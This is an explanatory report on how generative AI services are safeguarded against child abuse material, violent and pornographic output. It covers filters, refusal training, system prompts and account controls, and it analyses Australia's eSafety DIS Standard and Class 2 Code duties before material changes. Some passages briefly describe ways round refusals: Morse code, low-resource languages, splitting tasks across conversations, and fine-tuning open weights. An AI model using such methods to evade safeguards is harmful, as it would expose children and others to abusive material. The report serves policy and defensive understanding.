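# Safety features for high-risk generative AI services: what regulators require before a change, and whether default settings reduce harmful output

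## How generative AI services produce harmful output and where safeguards sit

Generative AI services produce text, images, audio or video on request. Their output can include sexual images of children, instructions for violence, and pornography that a child may see. Providers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are features, settings or processes that lower the chance of harmful output. Some safeguards run on every request, some run until a user turns them off, and others run only after someone turns them on.

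Before changing a service, providers must now identify and adopt safeguards that could reduce harmful output, under rules set by a few regulators. The most explicit rule is in Australia, where the independent online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), made a binding standard in 2024 for "designated internet services" (the DIS Standard). This broad legal category includes many websites and apps, among them many generative AI services. Section 24 applies when a provider plans a material change, meaning one significant enough to require an assessment first. According to eSafety's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024), providers of certain services must then assess which features and settings could minimise the risk from the most serious kinds of material, and build in the most appropriate and effective ones. How effective a safeguard can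 be depends a good deal on where it sits in the service, because its position determines what information it can use.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed person to an image service and asks it to show that person naked. The seriousness of the request depends on facts that the photograph may not establish, especially the person's age and whether they consented. Several parts of the service will handle the request, and the developer shaped the earliest of them long before the user made it.

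The first safeguards apply to training data. Developers collect an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, and clean them before training a model. Google's *Progress update* (2025) on child safety describes two cleaning tools. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known abuse images, while classifiers are separate models that label material as allowed or not allowed. In early 2025 Google found child sexual abuse material in datasets it was preparing, removed it and reported it. A filter at this stage checks items one at a time and cannot account for future users, their requests or what the model will later combine. The last of these limits is serious for images. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), from the American child-protection nonprofit Thorn, points out that a model can learn adult sexual content from some pictures and children's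 appearance from others, then combine them, even if its training set contained no abusive images. Thorn therefore advised developers of open source models to keep the two kinds of picture out of the same training set.

The developer then trains the model in two steps. Pre-training on the whole dataset gives it broad abilities, and post-training shapes how it responds, usually by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Models learn to refuse requests during post-training. A refusal can draw on the typed words, the uploaded photograph and the earlier conversation together, including context that a simple word filter would miss. But because refusal is learned, it can fail on inputs unlike those in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives examples: requests in Morse code, requests in languages with little training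 data such as Swahili, and a harmful task that the user splits into innocent-looking questions across separate conversations. In the last case, each conversation may contain nothing for the model to refuse. Developers can also try to suppress an ability outright, such as making photorealistic nude images. This "unlearning" prevents some legitimate uses, and researchers have so far struggled to make it robust.

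The next safeguard is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider places ahead of each conversation. It might tell the model never to undress a person in a photograph. Google counts such instructions among its guardrails. A provider can rewrite them without retraining the model, so they are among the cheapest safeguards to add before a change and among the easiest to lose during one. They cover only the cases their writer anticipated, and they work only to the extent that training has made the model follow them.

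An input filter can check the user's prompt before the model generates anything. In 2024 Google reported more than 600 instances of apparent child sexual abuse material that users had uploaded as prompts to its generative AI products and that hash-matching had detected. Hash-matching recognises only images already on a list, so it does not block the ordinary photograph in the example, and the classifier has to catch the typed instruction instead. Because an input filter cannot check the resulting picture, it has little information for detecting harm if the user words the request indirectly or the model turns a harmless request into a harmful picture.

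An output filter checks the finished material before the user gets it. This is an advantage in the example because nudity is visible in the picture however the user worded the request. Age is harder to check because a classifier can only estimate how old someone looks, and the picture doesn't show whether the person consented. Users cannot adjust the thresholds on some of Google's filters, including those against child sexual abuse material.

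Account controls are the only safeguard here that works across a person's separate requests. A provider that keeps records can link a user's repeated attempts, then warn, slow down or suspend the user. This requires knowing who is making each request, which a company whose model runs inside another firm's app may not know. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for businesses that build on the company's Claude models, describes a partial remedy in which a business can choose to pass on a cryptographically scrambled ID for each user, so that Anthropic can pinpoint violations more precisely. Suspension also usually comes after the service has received, and perhaps fulfilled, a harmful request.

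Large developers put safeguards at several of these points. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team that writes policy, influences training, tests for harmful output, enforces rules in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse. The eSafety Commissioner says the most effective solutions put safeguards on training data, user prompts and outputs. Layers help partly because one can catch what another misses. If an input filter misses 10% of harmful requests and an output filter misses 10% of harmful results, together they miss 1%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Often the mistakes will be related. For example, a request in Morse code that gets past the input filter may produce an answer in Morse code, which the output filter may also miss.

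All this assumes that the provider runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the provider's system prompt, filters or user accounts. Only the protections from training remain, and the user can weaken those by training the model further. The developer cannot recall the weights after release.

### Three routes to harmful output

eSafety's guidance sorts the risks by how the harmful output comes about, and the stages above matter to different degrees in each case.

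A service may generate harmful or incorrect material in response to an innocuous prompt. Input filters are of little use in these cases, so prevention depends on cleaner training data and output filters. Thorn gave the risk of innocuous prompts producing abuse material as one reason for cleaning training data.

A service may also produce harmful material because a user explicitly asks for it, as in the photograph example. The service can intervene at every stage, but a user who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again. For this reason, the eSafety Commissioner warns that even a general-purpose service with clear prohibitions typically carries some risk that people will get round its safeguards.

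Finally, someone may have optimised the system for such material. eSafety's examples are bespoke pornography generators, "nudify" models and virtual girlfriend apps, all of which it rates as more likely to generate high impact material. In the other two cases a safeguard protects the product from failure or misuse, but here it may restrict the product's intended use, so the provider has a commercial reason to keep it weak. Some of these systems have no cooperative provider. Thorn described offenders who further train widely shared models on abuse images to produce new images of the same children.

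### Harmful output rate and false refusal rate

Tests of safeguards often report a harmful output rate and a false refusal rate. The harmful output rate is the share of test prompts that yield material the test defines as harmful. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Either rate can mislead on its own. For example, a service that refuses every request has a harmful output rate of zero, but it also blocks every legitimate request.

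To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a tester sends a service 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 legitimate ones. The model produces harmful material for 40% of the harmful prompts that reach it, and the provider is choosing between two input filters.

| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts the filter stops | 0 | 900 | 975 |
| Harmful outputs | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Harmful output rate | 40% | 4% | 1% |
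| Legitimate prompts the filter stops | 0 | 20 | 250 |
| False refusal rate | 0% | 2% | 25% |

Filter B's harmful output rate is a quarter of filter A's, but it wrongly blocks far more requests. If real requests behave like the test prompts, then on a service with a million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful, filter A would let through 40 harmful outputs a day and wrongly block 19,980 requests. Filter B would let through 10 and wrongly block 249,750. Choosing B would therefore prevent 30 more harmful outputs a day but add nearly 230,000 refusals. A provider might accept that many extra refusals to stop child sexual abuse material, but they would be hard to justify for crime fiction that goes a little too far.

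Rare harms also lower a filter's precision. Thorn defines precision as true positives divided by all positive predictions, which for a filter is the share of its blocks that are correct. Filter A catches 90% of harmful prompts, but only about 4% of its blocks on the million-request service are correct, because legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones.

The harmful output rate also depends on how many attempts the tester makes. If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, a user who makes ten attempts has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. Some developers therefore report the share of attacks that succeed within ten attempts, which is not comparable with a single-attempt rate.

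### The Australian content classes

A test's definition of harmful output may differ from what a regulator restricts. Australian law takes its categories from the National Classification Scheme, which rates films, publications and computer games. R18+ covers high-impact material restricted to adults. X18+ covers sexually explicit material showing actual sex between consenting adults. Refused Classification (RC) covers material beyond both. Under the Online Safety Act, "class 1" covers material that is or would likely be RC, and "class 2" covers X18+ and R18+ material. eSafety subdivided these classes so that industry could deal with the worst material first.

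| Class | What it contains, in brief | Film rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, extreme crime and violence | RC |
| 1B | Other crime and violence, and drug-related material, without justification | RC |
| 1C | Pornography showing specific fetish practices | RC |
| 2A | Pornography showing actual sex between consenting adults | X18+ |
| 2B | Realistically simulated sex, high-impact nudity, and high-impact violence, drug use, language or themes such as suicide | R18+ |

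The DIS Standard covers class 1A and 1B material. The Class 2 Code, a 2025 industry code, covers class 1C and class 2 material, mainly to keep it from children. AI-generated material counts the same as any other.

The boundaries between these classes are hard to turn into a filter. If the person in the photograph is a child, the naked image would fall in class 1A. If the person is an adult, it may be only high-impact nudity, class 2B, whether or not that adult agreed, because the classes describe what material shows. (Non-consensual sharing of intimate images comes under a separate set of government expectations.) A classifier that misjudges apparent age by a few years can therefore confuse class 1A with class 2B. Class 1B is hard to filter for a different reason. The words "without justification" require a judgement about literary, artistic, educational, medical and scientific merit, and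 eSafety describes this class as more dependent on context and attaches lighter duties to it. Experiments on AI models use their own definitions, and many count as harmful some output that falls in none of these classes, such as false medical advice.

### Where "safety by design" comes from

The idea of acting before release predates generative AI services of this kind. The eSafety Commissioner's *Safety by design*, an early blog post, applied it to online platforms generally and announced a framework for technology companies. The framework followed the way software makers already built in security and privacy. The immediate concern was social media, where eSafety's research had found that 33% of young people experienced unwanted contact and content. The Commissioner argued that retrofitting protections after the damage would never be optimal. The post proposed four principles, but by 2024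 eSafety had settled on three, which make providers responsible for safety, give users control, and call for transparency and accountability.

In 2023 eSafety applied the approach to generative AI in a position statement that recommended, but did not require, measures across a system's whole life, from development onwards. In the press release, *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, warned that harms would get worse unless industry embedded guardrails "from the outset". That month eSafety had received its first reports of sexually explicit content that students had generated.

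Thorn's 2024 guidance, written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human and seven companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, narrowed the subject to child sexual abuse and made the advice more practical. It divided the work into developing, deploying and maintaining a model, and marked each measure as "significant" or "incremental" based on the contributors' estimates of its impact. It also asked developers to repeat their stress tests whenever a substantial update made a model measurably more capable in risky areas. Google and other companies committed to the principles voluntarily. In Australia, the DIS Standard, which took effect on 22 December 2024, legally requires certain services to carry out an assessment before making a material change.

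## Which services count as high-risk

A provider in Australia has to work out for itself whether its generative AI service is high-risk. The DIS Standard does not list services by name. It defines a "high impact generative AI" service by what users can make with it and how well the provider prevents them from making it. (The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" differently, mainly for AI in sensitive roles such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. A hiring tool that cannot produce a single picture can be high-risk in Europe, while a pornography generator is not high-risk there merely because of its output.)

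### What the definition covers

Section 6 of the DIS Standard, which eSafety made in 2024 under the full title *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard*, sets three conditions. A service counts as high-risk if it uses machine learning models to let users produce material, users can generate "synthetic high impact material" with it, and it lacks controls that make the risk of that immaterial.

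The machine learning condition is easy to meet. It covers services that create new content and services that edit existing content, for example by turning a real photograph into a deepfake.

For a generative service, high impact material means films and computer games that have received, or would probably receive, an X18+ or RC rating, and publications with equivalent ratings. R18+ material does not count for these services, but it does for websites whose main purpose is to give access to high impact material posted by users. The eSafety Commissioner explained this difference in 2024 by saying that a site devoted to R18+ material or worse poses a higher risk of class 1A and 1B material than a generative service capable of R18+ output.

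Even so, the threshold extends beyond class 1 material, the subject of the DIS Standard. A service that generates X18+ pornography counts as high-risk even if it has never produced class 1 material. One reason to include such services is the risk, described by Thorn, that a model able to make pornography may also be able to make abuse material.

Providers should assess the service as they offer it to users, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025). The underlying model's abilities alone therefore don't determine whether a service is high impact. If one company adds strict filters to a model and another offers the same model without any, the unfiltered service might be high impact when the filtered one is not.

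### When a risk is immaterial

eSafety treats a risk as immaterial if it is likely to have insignificant consequences or has a very low likelihood of occurring. In practice only likelihood matters. eSafety considers that the consequences of someone generating high impact material are almost always significant, which leaves a provider little room to argue that the harm would be minor. It has to show that the harm is very unlikely.

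The guidance doesn't give a number for "very low" or specify whether the likelihood is measured per request, per harmful request or per day. The service in the previous section gets a million requests a day and, with filter A, lets through 40 harmful outputs. If all 40 were X18+ or RC, the chance of producing such material would be 0.004% for any one request, 4% for a harmful request, and close to 100% for at least one request on a given day. eSafety's wording, a very low likelihood of this "occurring on the service", fits the daily figure best. But hardly any large service could then qualify as having an immaterial risk, and the eSafety Commissioner accepted in 2024 that some consumer-facing models may. Immaterial therefore cannot mean zero, but providers have no official figure to test against.

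The provider first judges for itself whether its service is high-risk, and it need not report that judgement. If eSafety asks, a provider that considers itself outside the category must produce its risk assessment. A provider that misjudges its category may breach the DIS Standard, which can lead directly to civil penalty proceedings. At the rates eSafety gave in December 2025, the maximum penalty for a company was A$49.5 million per contravention.

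### What a service gains by leaving the category

Because the definition excludes services with good enough controls, providers have an incentive to adopt them. A provider that makes high impact output very unlikely avoids several duties, depending on the risk tier its service then falls in. Tier 1 is for high risk of class 1A or 1B material, Tier 2 for moderate risk and Tier 3 for low risk. The high impact generative AI category has no tier of its own. The table compares some of the main duties under the DIS Standard.

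| Duty | High impact generative AI | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and adopt safety features before a material change (section 24(2)) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prohibit class 1A and 1B material in the terms of use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detect and remove known child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disrupt and deter attempts to make or share child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material | Yes | Yes | No | No |
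| Prevent the AI from producing such material, and test models regularly for that risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Act to keep out users known to be under 18 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tell eSafety about new features that significantly raise the risk of high impact output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A general-purpose service may be able to move to Tier 2 by reducing the risk of high impact output, but a pornography generator cannot. Even with excellent protections against child sexual abuse material, it would stay in the high-risk category because the X18+ material it is designed to make also counts. Halving the likelihood of high impact output does not change a service's category if the remaining risk is more than immaterial, although it may help the provider meet the duties that apply within the category.

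The design also has a drawback, because a service that leaves the high-impact category no longer has an express duty to test its models regularly for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror output. The provider still has a reason to test, since the exclusion lasts only as long as the controls work. If users find a reliable way round them, the service becomes high impact again, whether or not the provider has noticed.

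A service that leaves its defined category and fits no other must assess its own risk. eSafety requires a written plan and method, people with relevant expertise, and an analysis of likely changes to the service and its surroundings. The method must cover 13 matters as far as they are relevant, including the ages of likely users, the risk that generative features will produce high impact material, and the controls against that risk. A provider can skip the assessment by accepting Tier 1.

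The DIS Standard excludes R18+ material from "high impact material" only for services in the high impact generative AI category. For every other service the term includes R18+, so a provider that has left that category because it blocks X18+ and RC output must still consider R18+ output when it assesses its risk.

eSafety publishes indicators to help providers choose a tier, without saying how much weight each deserves. A service with no generative AI features leans towards Tier 3. Generative features that risk producing material rated R18+ or lower point to Tier 2, and features that risk R18+, X18+ or RC material point to Tier 1. R18+ appears in both of the upper tiers, and eSafety advises a provider whose service seems to fall between tiers to choose the higher one. These indicators are guidance and do not bind providers, but they make Tier 3 hard to justify for an ordinary consumer chatbot.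 Most chatbots that leave the category should therefore remain subject to section 24(2).

### The wider category in the Class 2 Code

The Class 2 Code also has a high impact generative AI category, with the same exception for immaterial risk as the DIS Standard, but the code covers different material. eSafety registered the code on 9 September 2025 and it took effect on 9 March 2026, according to the regulator's web page *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. eSafety lists five kinds of restricted material: online pornography, high impact sexually explicit content, content about self-harm, high impact violence, and instructions for violence. Several of these can include R18+ output, so a service may fall outside the DIS Standard's category but inside the code's.

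Industry associations wrote the code. Their draft of 26 February 2025, *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), gives each service a separate tier for each of five kinds of material. A service might be Tier 1 for self-harm material and Tier 3 for instructions for violence, with heavier duties for self-harm material. The provider can assess all five kinds together but must reach a separate result for each. A service whose sole or main purpose is to generate one of these kinds is automatically Tier 1 for that kind.

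A service falls in the category because of what any user can generate, but the draft sets its tier by the risk that Australian children will generate that material. An adult image generator with reliable age checks could therefore be in the category and still have a low-risk tier. The tier matters because the draft applies its own version of the section 24 duty only to Tier 1.

Under the draft, an ordinary service that leaves the high-risk category also has fewer risks to assess. It still has to assess the risk of children finding pornography and self-harm material, but no longer has to assess the other three kinds of material.

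### Five cases

A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a naked image. Whether it counts as high-risk under the DIS Standard depends on whom it can depict naked. A naked image of an adult may not count, because eSafety treats high-impact nudity as only R18+, but a sexualised image of a child does. The eSafety Commissioner accordingly said in 2024 that the category might include some nudify apps "without effective controls to prevent their application to children". An app that reliably refused photographs of children and never produced sexual acts could in theory fall outside the category, but even a small error rate on photographs of teenagers would make it difficult to show a very low likelihood of producing material that counts.

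The Class 2 Code covers adult images that the DIS Standard may not cover. eSafety groups high-impact nudity with online pornography, one of the five restricted kinds of material. Under the draft, an app whose main purpose is to generate such images would be Tier 1 without any assessment.

A general chatbot that blocks X18+ and RC material but can write R18+ scenes is closer to the boundary of the DIS Standard's high-risk category, and falls outside it if the blocks work well enough. The eSafety Commissioner used almost this example in 2024 and suggested that Tier 2 may be appropriate, which would keep the chatbot subject to section 24(2). The December 2025 guidance keeps the same indicators but drops the example from its list of risk profiles, so a provider now has less support for choosing Tier 2 over Tier 1.

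Under the Class 2 Code, whether the chatbot counts as high-risk depends on the kind of R18+ writing. Detailed sex or violence could make it high-risk. Strong language or drug use is less likely to, because none of the five kinds is specifically about either. A provider therefore cannot rely on the film rating alone and has to check its output against two lists.

Where users find a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or romantic partner, partly determines its regulatory category. A standalone app is normally a designated internet service, and the draft code confirms that a companion app can be high impact. eSafety says it is concerned about virtual girlfriend apps partly because interactivity can increase the impact of material under Australia's classification scheme.

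If the companion is a feature of a social media or messaging service, other codes apply. For all the codes on class 1C and class 2 material, the *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) defines an "AI companion chatbot feature" as one designed to simulate personal relationships through human-like conversation, as distinct from assistants that complete tasks or provide facts. Here too the feature must be able to generate one of the five restricted kinds of material, and it falls outside the definition if controls make that risk immaterial. A companion that reliably refuses to generate any of the five would fall outside both definitions even if a teenager came to depend on it, because the definitions concern what the chatbot produces. eSafety's *Age Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) lists chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful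 material among the regulator's first priorities for 2026.

A model that a developer sells to businesses through a programming interface is usually an "enterprise" service, which is regulated much more lightly. eSafety reserves this category for services whose account holders are organisations, whose main purpose is to support those organisations' activities, and which organisations usually buy for that reason. The DIS Standard lists pre-trained models that a business builds into its own product as one example. An enterprise service is automatically Tier 3, so section 24(2) does not apply, although its provider may still need a risk assessment before a material change. The Class 2 Code also puts enterprise services in Tier 3.

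A model that is available through a programming interface and could generate high impact material may appear to fit both categories. The DIS Standard classifies it by the service's main purpose, which favours the enterprise category. The heavier duties then fall on the business that offers the finished product to the public, while the company with the most influence over training has the fewest. This makes some sense, because the business chooses the audience and can add its own filters. But it did not train the model and may be unable to change it. eSafety acknowledges this problem in a note to section 22, which says that a provider that lacks visibility or control over part of its model must rely on the other measures available to it.

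The exemption applies to the service, not the company, so any public chatbot the developer also runs on the same model needs its own classification. eSafety distinguishes services by factors such as whether they have separate sign-ups, how users reach them and how closely their functions are integrated.

Finally, a website where users upload AI models for others to use is a "model distribution platform". eSafety puts these platforms in their own category, even if visitors can run an uploaded model on the site and produce high impact material. Section 24 does not apply to them. Their duties focus on the people who upload models. The terms of use must require them to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk of the model generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone is using a model to generate such material, it must take appropriate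 action, such as limiting access.

This is reasonable for models that people download and run elsewhere, since the platform controls neither the prompts nor the outputs. It is harder to defend where the platform runs the model itself and could filter both. If two websites offered the same pornography model to the same users, only the one that does not accept uploads would have to assess its safety features under section 24 before a material change. The website that accepts uploads must still disrupt and deter attempts to make child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, so the two websites' duties differ least for the worst content.

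The Class 2 Code is less clear about these platforms. The February 2025 draft exempts them from risk assessment. It mainly requires them to tell customers to obey Australian content laws, and to act against customers who don't. eSafety's December 2025 guidance lists them both among the services that must assess their risk and among those with no risk tier.

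## What counts as a material change and what must be done before it

A service's category determines what its provider must do before changing it. Under the DIS Standard, section 24(2) requires the provider to choose safety features and keep them, section 7(5) requires a new risk assessment, and section 33 requires the provider to notify eSafety. Each duty has its own trigger and exceptions, so one change can bring all of them into effect or only one.

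### What section 24(2) requires

Section 24(2) applies to high impact generative AI services, Tier 1 and Tier 2 services, and services that mainly store users' files. Before a material change, the provider must assess the kinds of features and settings it could build in to minimise the risks that people in Australia will generate, access or receive class 1A or 1B material through the service, and that the service will store it. For example, a company about to launch a video generator must assess other safety features it could add, as well as the prompt filter its engineers have already written.

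The provider must then determine which features and settings are the "most appropriate and effective". eSafety does not define "effective", but section 11 lists matters relevant to what is "appropriate". They include how far a measure would improve Australians' safety from class 1A and 1B material, and whether it is proportionate to the risk, given the service's scale and reach. The list is not exhaustive, but the eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) to the DIS Standard says the listed matters should be the primary consideration.

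The most effective feature may not be the most appropriate one. In the earlier example, filter B let through a quarter as many harmful outputs as filter A, but it wrongly blocked 25% of legitimate requests instead of 2%. Section 11 does not mention wrongly blocked requests, but the explanatory statement's notes on section 22 allow providers to consider whether a technology is more likely to falsely flag some groups' material. "Appropriate" has the same definition in sections 22 and 24(2), so a provider could reasonably make the same argument for filter A under section 24(2).

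Once the provider makes the change, the service must have the chosen features "at all times". If one of them is an output filter, and it crashes for an hour while the image generator keeps running, the service fails to meet this requirement for that hour. The provider can avoid this by making the generator stop whenever the filter does. The provider also cannot adopt a feature for a launch and quietly drop it afterwards. Replacing a feature with a better one should be acceptable, since the aim is to minimise risk, but section 24(2) sets out no procedure for this, so the safest course is to repeat the assessment first.

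Section 24(2) sets no minimum level of risk, so it applies even to a material change that makes the service safer. It also has no exception for features that are not "reasonably practicable", unlike sections 20 and 21, which deal with tools that detect known abuse and terrorist material. If a feature is impossible to build, the provider can argue that it "could" not incorporate it. An objection based on cost is harder to fit into the wording, and the provider would have to argue that the feature is disproportionate.

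The provider makes the choice itself and does not need approval. eSafety can demand the most recent assessment by written notice. The provider must also keep records of what it did to comply for at least two years after the end of the calendar year in which it acted, so it must keep records of a March 2026 assessment until at least the end of 2028.

It is less clear how far eSafety can second-guess a provider's choice. On a lenient reading, a provider complies if it assesses the options honestly and adopts whatever it judges best, while on a stricter reading the features must actually be the most appropriate and effective ones. The provider has to decide "on the basis of the assessment", which at least rules out a choice that its own findings contradict. If a provider's tests showed that an output filter stopped far more abuse images than a list of banned words, the provider would struggle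 to justify adopting only the list.

How much section 24(2) adds depends on the service. Section 22 already requires high impact generative AI services to prevent child sexual exploitation and pro-terror output, whether or not they change anything. For them, section 24(2) matters more for other class 1 material, such as extreme violence and detailed instructions for crime or drug use. Section 22 does not apply to Tier 2 chatbots. Most of their providers' other duties concern terms of use, staff and responses to reports, so section 24(2) is the main rule about how providers design these chatbots.

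Launching a service is not a change to it, so a provider could launch with weak safeguards and have no duty under section 24(2) until it first makes a material change. This gap may be short because generative AI services change so often, but it is odd for a rule based on safety by design.

### The separate duties to reassess and notify

Under section 7(5), a provider must not make a material change to a service unless it has first assessed the risk of the service "as proposed to be changed", or the change will not increase the risk of class 1A or 1B material. This requirement is meant to keep the service in the right category. The eSafety Commissioner distinguishes it from section 24, which concerns safety features, but allows providers to use one process for both.

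| | Section 7(5) | Section 24(2) | Section 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | All designated internet services | High impact generative AI, Tier 1, Tier 2 and file storage | All designated internet services |
| Trigger | A material change | A material change | Adding, removing or disabling a feature or function |
| Exception | The change will not increase the risk of class 1A or 1B material | None | The provider reasonably believes the change will not significantly increase the risk of high impact output |
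| Timing | Before the change | Before the change, then continuously | As soon as practicable after the decision, and again after the change |
| Result | A risk assessment and risk tier | Safety features in the service | A notice to eSafety |

Section 7(5) applies even to services that are otherwise exempt from risk assessment, including enterprise services and high impact generative AI services. It makes the most difference to a service that could move up a tier. Suppose a Tier 3 service plans to add an image generator. Section 24(2), which requires providers to consider safety features, does not apply to Tier 3. But section 7(5) requires the provider to assess the service with the generator included. If the result is Tier 1 or Tier 2, section 24(2) should apply before the launch.

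The exceptions also protect providers to different degrees. Under section 33, a provider that reasonably but wrongly believes a new feature is low-risk has not broken the rule. The exception in section 7(5) depends on whether the change will in fact increase the risk, so a provider that skips the assessment and is wrong is in breach even if its belief was reasonable. A provider may also need to do much of the assessment to find out whether this exception applies.

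Section 33 requires two notices, one after the provider decides on the change and one after it takes effect. The binding deadline for the first notice is "as soon as practicable" after the decision, so a provider that decides in January to launch a feature in June should not wait until June to give it. The eSafety Commissioner also considers it good practice to notify within two weeks of a new feature or functionality change. Section 33 creates no waiting period and does not require the Commissioner's consent, so the first notice mainly gives the Commissioner time to ask questions.

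Section 33 also covers removing a feature or making it inoperable, although the 2024 guidance mentions only additions when it summarises the section. Many safeguards are features, so a provider that switches off its output filter would normally have to notify eSafety.

### The weaker duty in the Class 2 Code

Measure 10.17 of the Class 2 Code resembles section 24(2), but almost every difference in wording makes the measure weaker. The table uses the February 2025 draft of the eSafety Commissioner's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), but only the registered wording binds providers.

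| | Section 24(2) of the DIS Standard | Measure 10.17 of the draft code |
|---|---|---|
| Services | High impact generative AI, Tier 1, Tier 2 and file storage | High impact generative AI that is Tier 1 for the kind of material concerned |
| Changes | Any material change | A material change "likely to significantly increase the risk" |
| People protected | Anyone in Australia | Children in Australia |
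| Features to assess | Those the provider "could" incorporate | Those it "could reasonably" incorporate |
| Features to adopt | The "most appropriate and effective" | Those identified, "where appropriate" |
| Duration | "At all times" | Not specified |

The limit to significant increases in risk probably excludes the most cases. A provider that redesigns its chatbot without making restricted material much easier for children to generate has nothing to assess under measure 10.17, though section 24(2) may still apply. The word "reasonably" also lets the provider leave costly or awkward features out of the assessment. Under section 24(2), the provider would have to consider those features and could reject them only at the next step, which leaves a record for eSafety to examine.

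The words "where appropriate" in measure 10.17 weaken the duty to adopt safety features. Under section 24(2), the provider judges which features are most appropriate and must then adopt them. Under measure 10.17, it can also judge whether applying a feature is appropriate, and the features it applies need only "help to mitigate" the risk, even if others would be more effective. A provider could identify reliable age checks as the best protection, decide that they would drive away too many adults, and add a warning message instead. eSafety could challenge that decision, but the wording would support its case less than section 24(2) would.

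Read literally, measure 10.17 also misses changes that move a service into Tier 1, because it applies only to services already in that tier. Suppose a chatbot is Tier 2 for sexually explicit material, and its provider plans a romantic persona that would make it Tier 1. The measure does not apply before the change, and once the chatbot is Tier 1, it is too late for a prior assessment. The draft does require a new risk assessment when a change would move a service up a tier, but it does not expressly require the provider to complete it before the change. Section 7(5) avoids the problem by requiring an assessment of the changed service in advance.

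The code's notification rule is looser as well. Providers in Tiers 1 and 2 must tell eSafety about significant changes likely to materially raise or lower the risk of children generating restricted material. They can report these changes in an annual report and need not disclose confidential information. The draft's guidance says they should ideally report changes that raise the risk before announcing them publicly, but does not require it.

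Measure 10.26 sets a similar duty for services that also give access to pornography or self-harm material they did not generate. It applies only if a change "will" significantly increase the risk of children seeing the material, whereas measure 10.17 applies if a change is likely to increase the risk of children generating it. The draft is therefore slightly stricter about generation than about access.

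Section 24(2) is therefore the stricter requirement. It is also enforced more directly, because under the Online Safety Act a provider that breaches a standard is immediately liable to a civil penalty, while one that breaches a code is liable only if it disobeys a direction to comply. The two texts differ partly because of who wrote them. In May 2023 eSafety refused to register the industry's draft class 1 code for designated internet services because the draft lacked appropriate community safeguards, and then wrote the DIS Standard itself. It accepted an industry code for class 2 material.

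According to the explanatory statement, the DIS Standard does not limit lawful expression, because Australian law does not permit people to generate, access or distribute the material it covers. That argument does not apply to pornography that adults may lawfully watch. Requiring the most effective protection for children at all times could restrict adults considerably, which is a fair reason to include words such as "reasonably". It is a weaker reason to confine measure 10.17 to Tier 1 services, since Tier 2 services also carry a moderate risk to children.

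### What "material" means

Sections 7(5) and 24(2) of the DIS Standard both depend on the term "material change". The Standard does not define it, although section 6 defines dozens of other terms, including "violence" and "store". The explanatory statement's notes on sections 7, 24, 33 and 34 repeat the term without explaining it, and the February 2025 draft of the Class 2 Code uses it without defining it. The eSafety Commissioner comes closest to an explanation in the 2024 guidance, saying that section 7(5) keeps services that undergo "substantial changes" in the right category.

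Section 7(5) of the DIS Standard makes an exception for material changes that do not increase the risk, so a change can be "material" without being risky. Measure 10.17 supports this reading, since it covers only material changes that are likely to increase risk significantly.

Other changes may also count as material, judging by what section 8 requires a risk assessment to cover. The assessment must look ahead to likely changes in the service's functionality, purpose or scale. Where relevant, it must also consider how people create material with the service, the terms of use, the ages of likely users, and the controls on generative AI features. Because eSafety wants providers to base their assessments on these facts, a workable test is whether a change could alter one of them enough to make the last assessment unreliable.

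This is an inference from the text, and a provider could argue that "substantial" covers only large changes to the product, such as a new tool or a redesign, and not small edits to a model's instructions. That test would be easier to apply, because engineers usually know when they are releasing something big. But the object of the DIS Standard is to manage risk effectively, and a test based on size would miss some of the changes most likely to matter, because a small edit can undo a safeguard.

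Under the broader test, a provider that treated every change as material would spend much of its time on paperwork, because developers of generative AI services may change prompts, filters and models many times a month. The provider could reduce this work by deciding in advance which kinds of change need a full assessment and which need only a quick check, and writing down the reason for each decision. The DIS Standard does not set a minimum length for the assessment under section 24(2), so the assessment of a simple change could be short.

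### Five changes to a chatbot

Suppose a general chatbot is Tier 2 under the DIS Standard. It writes text and creates pictures from written descriptions, with filters on both. Its provider is considering five changes.

A new tool for editing uploaded photographs is the clearest case of a material change. It adds a function and changes how people create material, because users can now alter pictures of real people, including children. The provider would have to assess the service's risk under section 7(5), since users could make sexualised images of real children in a way they could not before. It would also have to choose safety features under section 24(2), for example by comparing a block on edits that remove clothing with a filter on the finished pictures. It would have to notify eSafety too, unless it had good grounds to think the tool would not significantly increase the risk of high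 impact output. For a Tier 2 service, high impact output includes R18+ material, so those grounds may be hard to find.

A silent model update is harder to classify. The provider replaces the model behind the chatbot with a newer one, but users see the same name, buttons and price. Nothing in section 33 clearly applies, because the provider has not added or removed a feature. But the new model may follow instructions better, draw more realistic people or refuse different requests, so the old test results may no longer hold. If so, the update is a material change on the broader test. Thorn advises repeating stress tests after an update that makes a model measurably more capable in risky areas, which is a sensible threshold. An update that only makes answers faster would not meet it.

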